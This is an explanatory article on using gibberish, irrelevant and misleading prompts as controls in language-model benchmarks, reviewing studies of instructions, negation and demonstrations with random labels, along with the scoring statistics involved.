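# Gibberish and semantically empty prompts as controls in language-model evaluation

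## What is a gibberish or empty prompt control, and what is it meant to separate?

A gibberish or empty prompt control is a comparison condition in tests of language models. Researchers take a prompt (the text a model receives before it answers), delete part of it or replace that part with something that has no relevant meaning, and rerun the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The replacement may be a string of nonsense characters, a row of dots, some "lorem ipsum" or a readable paragraph about something else. If the model scores higher with the original words, their meaning probably contributed to the result. If the two scores match, any gain over a prompt without that part must come from something other than what the words mean.

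Such a control prompt keeps some features of the real prompt, such as its length or layout, but removes its meaning. It serves the same purpose as a sugar pill in a drug trial. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), which tests whether small code-writing models can repair their own errors, pairs each condition that has real content with a "placebo" that has the same structure but no task-relevant content.

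### How a prompt becomes a score

An invented multiple-choice item shows the parts of a prompt that a researcher might replace.

| Part of the prompt | Text in the invented example |
|---|---|
| System text: standing text that the developer puts ahead of everything else | You are a helpful assistant. |
| Instruction: what to do | Answer the science question below. Think before you choose. |
| Demonstration: a worked example | Which planet is nearest the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth. ANSWER: B |
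| Question | Which gas makes up most of the air? (A) Oxygen (B) Argon (C) Nitrogen (D) Carbon dioxide |
| Answer-format rule | End with a line that reads ANSWER: and one letter. |

The parts of a real prompt are harder to separate. According to the *task configuration* documentation page for lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that runs benchmarks, the software puts the task instruction before every prompt and, with chat models, sends it as part of the system text. In the template from *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), one sentence both asks for step-by-step thinking and fixes the closing phrase of the answer, so replacing it with gibberish removes the format rule along with the instruction. Researchers therefore often leave some scaffolding in a control prompt, meaning the few ordinary words the model needs to answer in a usable form.

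A tokenizer first cuts the whole prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is often a single token, while a string like "tkkvra" usually breaks into several, so gibberish tends to have more tokens than an instruction with the same number of characters. Each token has a position in the sequence, and the model computes its answer from all the tokens that come before it. Added text therefore enters the computation even if it is meaningless.

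Scoring comes next, usually in two steps. For the question above, a program looks for "ANSWER:" and takes the letter after it (extraction), then compares that letter with the correct one, C (matching). The share of responses that yield an answer at the extraction step is the parse rate. Conventions differ for the remaining responses. *Standard Scorers*, from the documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a pattern-based scorer that marks a response incorrect if the pattern finds nothing. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses the same rule, and its manual check of 200 responses found 98.5% of the extractions correct. According to *ABCD* (2026), the scoring code of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with up to ten options per question, picks an option at random instead. lm-evaluation-harness can apply both a strict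 and a flexible extraction rule to the same outputs, producing two scores.

This matters for control prompts because a change of wording can change the score without changing what the model gets right. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma-2, a 2024 model from Google, on a school science benchmark with twelve versions of the prompt. When the scoring program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model graded the written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. More recent figures are reassuring, since the main extraction rules in *ABCD* can handle about 98% of written answers for most models, but those runs used ordinary prompts with the format rule in place.

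### Why a gain need not come from meaning

Suppose that adding an instruction to a prompt raises accuracy on a benchmark from 50% to 60%. The model may have done better because it understood the instruction, but the instruction also made the prompt longer, moved the question to a later position, introduced words such as "answer" and "question", and perhaps added a line break or a colon that hints at the expected form of the reply. Any of these could account for some of the ten points. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) has a similar list for feedback prompts, and adds that a prompt asking for another attempt also gives the model another attempt. In its tests on small code models, no type of feedback beat blind resampling, which draws the same number of fresh answers without feedback.

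*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how much prompt length alone changes a model's internal state. It compared prompts with and without demonstrations on twelve models with public weights. The demonstrations made the prompts five to eight times longer, so a third condition replaced them with random text of the same length. For each condition, Ovcharov recorded the model's internal state (a long list of numbers) at the point where it must classify the text, and measured how far that state had moved from the state without demonstrations, as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. In Llama 3.3 70B, real demonstrations moved the state by 0.319 and random text by 0.252, or 79% as far. In Qwen3 32B, the figures were 0.157 and 0.017, or 11%.

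So the presence of text may account for most of a change in one model and very little in another, and the control is needed to tell which. These changes are measured as distances between internal states, and a larger distance does not necessarily mean a better answer. Across the models, the raw distance hardly predicted whether demonstrations helped (a correlation of 0.20). Ovcharov also acknowledges that random text differs from real demonstrations in more than meaning, since its tokens are less predictable and come in a different mix, and it has no syntax.

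Sometimes the control shows that added length does almost no harm. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested whether persuasive but false text can make a model abandon a correct answer about a picture. Neutral paragraphs of the same length left accuracy close to 100% over several rounds, while persuasive paragraphs caused large drops, so the harm came from the content rather than the length. However, all the models started at 100%, so this control could detect a drop in accuracy from added length but not a gain.

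### The kinds of control

Every kind of gibberish or empty prompt removes other features of the original prompt along with its meaning. What the comparison can show depends on which features remain.

| Control | Example | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | (the part is absent) | Meaning, length, format cues, the shift in position | The rest of the prompt |
| Filler tokens | . . . . . . | Meaning, vocabulary, grammar, variety | Number of tokens, position of the question |
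| Random characters (a gibberish prompt) | zq!7aa m%r'0v tkkvra | Meaning, real words, grammar | Variety of tokens; length and layout, if the researcher matches them |
| Placeholder text | lorem ipsum dolor sit amet | Any statement about the task | The look of words, sentences and paragraphs |
| Shuffled real text | science choose the below answer think | Word order, and with it most of the sentence's meaning | The vocabulary, including words that give away the topic; length |
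| Irrelevant prompt | The keeper cleaned the lighthouse lens every winter. | Any connection with the task | Fluent language and a meaning of its own |
| Misleading prompt | Say which option has the most letters. | The correct instruction | Fluent language, the form of a command, often the topic |

The nonsense strings in the table come from *Spurious Prompts*, by Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026). They asked a language model to write prompts in which 65% to 90% of the tokens are nonsense. The prompts could still include up to about twenty plain English words before the final formatting rule, which was also in English. If such a prompt scores well, the remaining English is one possible reason.

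Shuffling preserves even more of the original text. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that models' accuracy at counting the items in a list depended on the kind of item. If that dependence came only from readable meaning, shuffling the tokens inside each item should have removed it, but substantial differences remained, especially in the stronger model. Either scrambled words still carry much of their meaning or the mix of tokens matters by itself, and shuffling alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

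Irrelevant prompts still have meaning, and this can affect the result. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) examined a method in which a model reads several candidate solutions before giving a final answer, and does worse than when it solves the problem afresh. Off-topic solutions of similar length reproduced much of that loss, which suggests that the content of the relevant candidates didn't cause it. But 104 of the 192 wrong answers in the off-topic condition matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. This looks like copying, which would not be possible with a row of dots. The lighthouse prompt in the table has a similar problem in its original form, which Batorski and colleagues used as a sample of unrelated text. It asks for a field note about restoring a lighthouse lens. A model that obeys it will write the note instead of answering the question, which makes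 the prompt misleading rather than just irrelevant.

Different kinds of meaningless text are not interchangeable as controls, because one kind can help a model while another hurts the same model. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that repeated meaningless tokens can improve a model's reasoning, whereas random sentences can harm it.

### Presence effect and content effect

Three scores on the same questions are enough to divide up a gain. Call them $S_0$ with no added text, $S_c$ with the control prompt and $S_r$ with the real one. Then

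$$S_r - S_0 = (S_c - S_0) + (S_r - S_c)$$

The left side is the total gain. The first bracket is the presence effect, which comes from including text of this kind, regardless of its meaning. The second bracket is the content effect, which is what the real words add.

A hypothetical model scores 50% with no instruction, 56% with gibberish in place of the instruction, and 60% with the real instruction. Of the ten points gained, six are the presence effect (gibberish minus no instruction) and four are the content effect (real instruction minus gibberish), so one might conclude that most of the benefit had nothing to do with meaning. If the control is instead the instruction's own words in shuffled order, and the model scores 48% with it, the presence effect is −2 points and the content effect is 12, so the same model and instruction support the opposite conclusion.

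This does not show up in the arithmetic, because $S_c$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels. The two effects add up to the total gain whatever the control. The first bracket measures what the real instruction does by its presence only if the control affects the model just as the real instruction would with its meaning removed. Shuffled words may confuse a model in a way that an orderly sentence does not. In that case, the −2 reflects the shuffling, and the 12 overstates the effect of the meaning.

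Real measurements divide just as unevenly. In *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024) tested ten models with four demonstrations, then added instructions, then replaced the instructions with random English words of the same token length. They averaged the scores over ten datasets.

| Case | No instruction | Control | Real instruction | Presence effect | Content effect |
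|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, gibberish | 50 | 56 | 60 | +6 | +4 |
| Invented, shuffled text | 50 | 48 | 60 | −2 | +12 |
| GPT2-xl, random words (Shivagunde and colleagues) | 28.1 | 40.4 | 40.7 | +12.3 | +0.3 |
| Llama-2-70B, random words (Shivagunde and colleagues) | 49.1 | 48.2 | 64.5 | −0.9 | +16.3 |

GPT2-xl, a small model from 2019, gained almost as much from random words as from real instructions. Llama-2-70B, from 2023 and nearly fifty times larger, gained a great deal from real instructions and nothing from random words. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower control on somewhat newer models. The models had to predict which of two messages had changed a reader's mind, using prompts that described six persuasion strategies. The control was a generic request to analyse persuasiveness,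 at least as long as the real prompts but with no mention of the strategies. The real prompts scored 5.2 points higher than the control on Gemma-3-12B, 3.2 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.1 higher on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because the generic request still states the task, these differences measure the effect of describing the strategies, not the effect of the whole instruction.

### Standard error and chance level

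A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally hard questions would give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this wobble is the standard error. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, each simply right or wrong, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the fictional example of a model that scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.655 \times 0.345 / 5000} \approx 0.0067$, or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 64.2% to 66.8%.

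If the invented 60% above came from only 200 questions, its standard error would be 3.5 points and the interval would run from 53% to 67%, which includes the 56% for gibberish. Checking whether the difference between two prompts is real requires a paired test, because both prompts are tested on the same questions. The persuasion study had 807 pairs of messages, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.7 points for each score, so the 0.1-point lead on Gemini 1.5 Flash is negligible. Benchmark software often prints the standard error by default; lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* lists standard errors as part of the final results. The formula is an approximation for large $n$, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. One of its examples is a benchmark with 20 questions, where the formula would give a model that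 got them all right a standard error of exactly zero, which can't be right.

Any score should also be compared with the chance level, which is the average accuracy of blind guessing. It is 25% with four options, 10% with the ten options of the multilingual template and 50% for a choice between two messages. Scores can fall below chance when the scoring program counts every unreadable response as wrong. If a control prompt lowers the parse rate to 60%, for example, a pure guesser on a four-option test scores 15%. Under the random-choice rule of MMLU-Pro, the same guesser would score 25%.

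A control is also much less informative when scores are close to chance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Batorski and colleagues report that their two smallest models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, both scored 29.3% with gibberish and about 32% with readable but irrelevant prompts. Such a small gap is weak evidence that meaning makes no difference, because a model that can hardly answer the questions has little ability for any prompt to bring out.

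## If an irrelevant instruction works as well as a real one, has the model failed to understand instructions?

Control prompts are best known for their use in an argument about whether models understand instructions. If a model scores just as well after researchers replace its instruction with an unrelated sentence, it was probably not relying on the instruction's meaning, and one might conclude that it never understood the instruction. Webson and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, based this argument on more than 390 prompts. A year later, they and two colleagues gave people the same kinds of prompt, and the results led them to drop half of the argument.

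### One task in 31 wordings

The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). If Maria sold her bicycle on Tuesday, it follows that she has owned a bicycle, but not that she bought a car. Webson and Pavlick mainly used RTE, a set of such pairs with yes-or-no answers. They wrote 31 templates with slots for the two texts, and settled the wording before testing so that they couldn't favour templates that happened to work. The table shows one template of each kind, filled in with the invented pair about Maria.

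| Category | Templates | Example | Literal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | Maria sold her bicycle on Tuesday. Are we justified in saying that "Maria has owned a bicycle"? | Yes |
| Misleading, related task | 5 | Maria sold her bicycle on Tuesday. Can that be paraphrased as: "Maria has owned a bicycle"? | No |
| Misleading, unrelated task | 5 | Maria sold her bicycle on Tuesday. Is this French? Maria has owned a bicycle. | No |
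| Irrelevant | 5 | Maria sold her bicycle on Tuesday. Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "Maria has owned a bicycle"? | None |
| Null (no added text) | 6 | Maria sold her bicycle on Tuesday. Maria has owned a bicycle. | None |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. T5 and T0 were between them in size. T0 is a version of T5 that its developers trained further on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, none about inference between sentences. T0++ was trained on still more datasets.

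"Few-shot" mostly meant training here. For each template, the researchers wrapped between 4 and 256 labelled pairs in that template and updated the model's weights on them, with four different draws of pairs. Only GPT-3 saw its 16 labelled pairs as demonstrations in the prompt. To score an item, they checked whether the model gave "yes" or "no" the higher probability, so every item produced an answer and the parse rate could not affect the result. These are the median accuracies, in per cent:

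| Model | Labelled pairs | Instructive | Irrelevant | Misleading, related | Misleading, unrelated | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 32 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| T0, 3 billion | 32 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| T5, 11 billion | 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 16 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3 | 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50 |

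For the smaller T0, a sentence about zoning or fish stock did as well as a description of the task. The presence effect (irrelevant minus null) was 6.3 points, and the content effect (instructive minus irrelevant) was −0.5. For GPT-3, real instructions scored 4.3 points higher than irrelevant ones. Webson and Pavlick count this as no practical difference because it isn't statistically significant, but with one run and only five irrelevant templates, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. They say their case rests on how small the gaps are rather than on the significance tests, but that argument is stronger for T0 than for GPT-3.

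Some of the benefit of including any template came from punctuation. All five irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark, which shows that it is something to judge. When Webson and Pavlick removed this punctuation, ALBERT and the smaller T0 did substantially worse with irrelevant templates, while instructive templates worked just as well as before.

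### With no labelled pairs

Without any labelled pairs, only the T0 models scored clearly above chance. Webson and Pavlick list the score for each template, and averaging these by category gives a rather different picture:

| Model | Instructive | Misleading, related | Misleading, unrelated | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion | 65.7 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
| T0, 11 billion | 75.7 | 71.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 63.9 |
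| T0++, 11 billion | 82.4 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 57.7 | 62.3 |

Answering "yes" every time would score 52.7%. T0++ scores almost 25 points higher with real instructions than with irrelevant ones, and this gap grows with model size and the amount of instruction training. Most of the evidence that irrelevant instructions work as well as real ones therefore comes from the few-shot runs, where every template came with labeled examples of the inference task.

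Webson and Pavlick call the T0++ result positive, but they point to individual misleading templates that still did too well. T0++ scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the hypothesis was grammatical, about the same as when it asked whether "we are justified in saying" it. Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. Their point is fair, but the comparison makes the misleading template look stronger than it was, because "Are we justified" was the weakest of the ten instructive templates for T0++ and the best reached 87%.

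Webson and Pavlick's conclusion is narrower than the title of their paper suggests. They found limited evidence that models improve because they understand task instructions "in ways analogous to humans' use of task instructions". They treat a difference in performance between categories of prompt as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Their claim compares models with people, but in 2022 they were assuming how people would respond to the prompts. T0++ scored 72% with a remark about Middle English losing its inflections, and they found it hard to imagine a person doing so well with that prompt.

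### "Cat" for yes and "dog" for no

Separate experiments varied the target words, the two words that stand for the answers. They compared "yes" and "no" with near-synonyms ("agree" and "disagree"), arbitrary pairs ("cat" and "dog") and reversed pairs ("no" for yes). The choice of target words mattered far more than the choice of template. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's score by 22.2 points after 32 labelled examples. The smaller T0 learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". With many arbitrary pairs, it struggled to reach 60% even after 64 examples.

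So the models were somewhat sensitive to the meaning of words. But they also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree", even though those words have the right meaning. This looks more like a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" than an understanding of the answer words. The answer-word results are weaker evidence about instructions, because no template told the model to reply "cat" if the hypothesis follows, so the model had to infer that rule from the labelled pairs.

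### A case where the sentence mattered

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, borrowed these categories and got the opposite result. They tested text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps. Here are ten of their seventeen conditions:

| Added phrase | Category | Accuracy (%) |
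|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Instructive | 78.7 |
| First, | Instructive | 77.3 |
| Let's think | Instructive | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3 |
| (nothing) | No added text | 17.7 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5 |
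| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1 |

The worst instructive phrase scored 45.7%, far above the best irrelevant one. "Let's think step by step" scored 63 points higher than the average irrelevant phrase (the content effect), which itself scored about 2 points lower than no phrase at all (the presence effect).

Part of the reason is where the phrase goes. Kojima and colleagues put it at the start of the model's answer, directly after "A:", for the model to continue. A second prompt then included all the text so far and asked for the final number. Unlike "It's a beautiful day", "Let's think step by step" leads naturally into a worked solution. So does "First,", which scored almost as well even though it isn't an instruction. The content of the phrase therefore mattered enormously, but the result doesn't show that the model understood a request.

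The two benchmarks also differ in what an instruction can add. A pair of sentences with a question mark needs only a one-word judgement, but a multi-step problem needs intermediate results, which this model seldom worked out well without a cue. Many current models write these steps unprompted, so the phrase can add less.

### What people do with the same prompts

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo et al., 2023) measured how people respond to these prompts instead of assuming it. The researchers collected 597 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept 504 after excluding people who had rushed. Each person answered one test question, so nobody could learn from earlier ones, and then four more to check whether they could do the tasks at all. The researchers lightly edited 22 of the old templates and combined them with easy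 examples to make 194 items: 60 instructive, 50 misleading, 60 irrelevant and 24 null.

Unlike the 2022 study, this one used hand-picked examples for its misleading prompts, so that obeying the instruction and doing the inference task always gave opposite answers. A model that always obeyed the instruction would therefore score 0% on the inference task.

When given irrelevant prompts, people did the inference task anyway. With the remark about Middle English, they scored 79%, above the 72% that had seemed so implausible for a person a year earlier. T0++ and Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned version of T5) each scored 83%, GPT-4 scored 75% and GPT-3.5 scored 67%. Each model's score comes from only 12 items, so one answer changes it by about 8 points.

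People responded to misleading prompts differently from most of the models. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored 0% on inference. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%, on five items each. Across all ten misleading templates, GPT-4 came closer to people than the other models, though its scores varied widely between templates. In the published abstract, Webson and colleagues reject the earlier argument based on irrelevant prompts but keep the one based on misleading prompts.

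In a small pilot, students answered 32 questions under a single instruction, and some learned after each answer whether it was right for the inference task. One of these students, instructed to look for paraphrases, soon switched to inference because the feedback rewarded it. Another, whose instruction was about grammar, eventually did the same, while a third stayed confused. With so few people, the pilot only suggests that someone who understands an instruction may abandon it when the labels contradict it. This also bears on the few-shot results, because the models in 2022 had such labels in every few-shot condition.

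Testing people has also corrected other comparisons between humans and models. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), human accuracy on a comprehension test fell below GPT-4's when participants could no longer look back at the text.

### From equal scores to a lack of understanding

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The model scores the same with an irrelevant prompt as with the real instruction.
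2. So the instruction had no effect on the score.
3. So the model did not use the meaning of the instruction.
4. So the model did not understand the instruction.

Equal averages can come from very different behaviour. Webson and Pavlick also tried T0 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the task is to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Eight instructive templates averaged 62.1%, and eight misleading ones, such as a question about whether the pronoun "married" the person, averaged 62.0%. But five of the eight misleading templates scored exactly 63.5%, which is also the score for answering "no" every time. The model may well have been correctly answering "no" to the absurd question. Comparing answers item by item would have settled this.

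Even a true lack of effect doesn't show that the model ignored the instruction's meaning, because the rest of the prompt may already reveal the task, as a question with four numbered options does. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, removed the instruction from multiple-choice exam questions and kept the question, the options and the word "Answer:". Across 17 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy fell by only 1.9 points when the options had numbers, but by 5.7 with letters and 10.8 with Roman numerals. Some of this loss probably reflects format rather than knowledge, because they counted only exact matches and the missing instruction had also told the model to reply with nothing but the label.

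The model may also recognise that a sentence is irrelevant to the question and do the obvious task instead, as people did. That takes some grasp of the sentence, so equal scores could even be a sign of understanding. Models don't do this reliably, though. *KCIF* (2024) added instructions that didn't apply to the question, such as a rule for numerical answers when the answer was text, and accuracy fell by 5% to 20% when it should have stayed the same.

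A model can also learn the task from training. In the few-shot runs, labelled pairs teach it directly, and a model that has seen thousands of similar questions may have a default response to them. Experience seems to have a somewhat similar effect on Mechanical Turk workers. Webson and colleagues found that 29 people with no experience of language studies followed misleading instructions more strictly than an earlier group that included experienced workers.

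Showing that a model didn't use an instruction doesn't show that it failed to understand it. A student who has sat twenty multiple-choice exams skips the instructions on the cover page but could explain them if asked. Webson and Pavlick call this possibility "lack of compliance". They reply that models which ignored prompts altogether would score the same in every category, and the models they tested didn't. But those models could still have ignored only the sentences that didn't help, as the people in the 2023 study seem to have done. The related argument from demonstrations with wrong labels, which Webson and Pavlick cite in support, has similar problems.

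### Why misleading prompts are a better test

An experiment can distinguish between two hypotheses only if they predict different results. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of questions when it does the inference task, and on a share $s$ when it does the substitute task, and that it follows a misleading instruction on a share $f$ of the items. If the two tasks always have opposite answers, its inference score is

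$$f(1-s) + (1-f)\,a$$

With $a$ and $s$ both at 90%, a model that always obeys scores 10% and a model that never does scores 90%. An irrelevant or gibberish prompt gives them nothing to obey, so both models score 90% as long as the added text does no other harm. A high score under the gibberish prompts of Batorski and colleagues therefore doesn't show whether the model would have understood a real instruction.

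If a model's answers follow a misleading prompt, the model must have picked up a good deal of the prompt's meaning. If they don't, the model may have failed to understand the prompt, or it may have understood it but defaulted to answering the usual question.

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, tested negated prompts by taking 300 questions from each of nine datasets and asking for the correct answer, then for an incorrect one. For GPT-3 and the similar OPT models, the average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size, which is what would happen if the wording had no effect on the model's choice. A model that picks the same option both times is right once, so if its accuracy is $a$ on the original prompts, it is $1-a$ on the negated ones, and the average is one half for any $a$.

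The same arithmetic explains the paper's finding that larger models did worse on negated prompts. As $a$ rises with model size, $1-a$ falls. Larger models could produce this trend by ignoring the word "incorrect" while getting better at the questions, even if they were no worse at reading the word. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, showed the same trend. Three 13-year-olds, tested on questions from three of the datasets, scored an average of 31.3 points higher than the best method for models.

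### Models of 2025 and 2026

This trend has since reversed, at least in one family of models. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five sizes of Qwen3.5 multiple-choice questions, asking first for the right option and then for a wrong one. Their failure rate is the share of questions a model got right under the normal instruction that it still got right when told not to. The results below are for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The third column is 100 minus the published share of right answers when the model was told to be wrong, and the average is comparable to Jang and colleagues' 50%.

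| Parameters | Right when asked to be right (%) | Wrong when asked to be wrong (%) | Average (%) | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 65.0 | 43.7 | 54.3 | 79.8 |
| 2 billion | 80.3 | 23.4 | 51.8 | 92.1 |
| 4 billion | 91.7 | 65.4 | 78.5 | 36.1 |
| 9 billion | 94.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 20.1 |
| 27 billion | 97.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 0.5 |

From 0.8 to 2 billion parameters, the model follows the old pattern of getting better at the questions and worse at answering them wrongly on request. Above that size, it follows the instruction to answer wrongly more often. Instructions to report the opposite sentiment of a text or double the answer to a sum gave broadly similar results, with exceptions such as MultiArith, where the failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion.

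Wording mattered a lot in the middle of the range. On sentiment in financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57% over three phrasings of the instruction, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have followed some phrasings and almost entirely ignored others. Such a model is hard to describe as simply understanding or not understanding the request. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

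Larger models also sometimes fail to follow instructions. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) gave models a text and an instruction to translate, proofread or otherwise change it. When the text was itself a question, average accuracy was 5.1%, and in most of the failures that the researchers checked, the model had tried to answer the question. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, also did badly. The same tendency to do the most obvious task makes irrelevant prompts look effective.

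Even recent models struggle with negation inside a question. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that when a question is negated, models repeat the answer to the original question in 37% to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". Some readers might take the "not" in such an odd question for a slip, so a human baseline would help here as well.

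Researchers have also looked inside the models to help distinguish failing to understand an instruction from failing to use it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most models are nearly perfect on positive prompts and much worse on negated ones, but that negation does shift their internal scores for the candidate answers, though often too little to change which answer scores highest. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) finds that a model told not to do something partly suppresses what the instruction forbids, which suggests that it understands the instruction, but may still fail to comply. In these cases, accuracy alone would not show that the instruction had any effect.

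Habits learned in training are a plausible reason for the failures. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against training conventions, includes requests for deliberately wrong answers and notes that such requests are rare in instruction-tuning data. The strongest models seldom ignore more ordinary instructions. *MultiVerse* (2026) adds instructions about behaviour to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve, and GPT-6 Astra violated those about when to ask for clarification only 1.1% of the time. Averaged over all the models, violations were most common for instructions about clarification, response content and format, and which procedures to follow.

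## Do scrambled or mislabelled examples show that models ignore content?

Researchers have argued about demonstrations much as they have about instructions. If a model scores just as well when the answers in its worked examples are random, it can't have needed correct examples, and perhaps it ignores their content. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reported nearly equal scores with random and correct answers. Later experiments found that randomising the answers had large effects on some datasets and in larger models.

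### What a demonstration contains

Here is an invented prompt with three demonstrations and a fourth review for the model to classify:

```
The soup was cold and the waiter was rude.       negative
I wear these boots every day and love them.      positive
The battery died within a week.                  negative
Our room was bright and quiet.
```

The model continues the text, and its answer is the label it gives the highest probability. Its weights stay the same, so any benefit from the examples arises while it processes the prompt. This is called in-context learning. The examples supply at least four things: the pairing of each review with its label, the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect, and the layout. Min and colleagues destroyed different combinations of these. The table shows the first example altered in the same ways.

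| Version | First example | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. / negative | Nothing |
| Random labels | The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. / positive | Pairing |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | The library closes at six on Fridays. / positive | Pairing, kind of text |
| Random English words | The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. / lantern | Pairing, label set |
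| Inputs only | The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | Pairing, label set, layout |
| Labels only | negative | Pairing, kind of text, layout |

If each example gets one of two labels at random, about half the labels will be right by chance, so a model can learn neither the correct rule nor its opposite from them.

### The 2022 result

Min and colleagues tested six models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They scored each model in two ways, which is why the paper counts 12 models. Direct scoring picks the label that is most probable given the input, while channel scoring picks the label that makes the input most probable. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, and normally included 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They ran GPT-3 and one other model on only six datasets.

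| Change to the demonstrations | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Correct labels to random labels | 0 to 5 (average 2.6 in classification, 1.7 in multiple choice) |
| Task inputs to unrelated sentences from news sites | 3 to 16, with one exception |
| Random labels to random English words, direct scoring | 5 to 16 |
| Random labels to random English words, channel scoring | 0 to 2 |

Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels did about as badly as no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mostly specify the label set, the kind of input and the format, while the rule comes from pre-training. They wrote that their findings suggest models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the rule from the examples. They expected the same to hold for instructions, and cited Webson and Pavlick's results with irrelevant prompts as partial confirmation.

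Even at face value, this result doesn't show that models ignore the content of demonstrations. The kind of text and the set of labels are also content, and replacing either could lower scores by 16 points. The result suggests only that the models could do without the relation between an input and its label.

The evidence on that relation was also weaker than the averages suggest. With direct scoring, three of the models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so there was no above-chance accuracy for random labels to reduce. On one financial news dataset, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) by nearly 14 points. When every label was wrong instead of random, GPT-J lost almost 10 points across the classification tasks.

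### What the averages hid

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at datasets one by one. They ran GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, five times each, and added a useful control: shuffled labels, which are the correct labels dealt out again at random among the same examples. Shuffling breaks the pairing but keeps the number of labels of each kind. These are some of their accuracies for GPT-J, in per cent:

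| Dataset | No examples | Correct | Shuffled | Random | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 64.0 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| Financial news | 29.6 | 71.0 | 44.8 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 52.7 | 53.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 44.6 |
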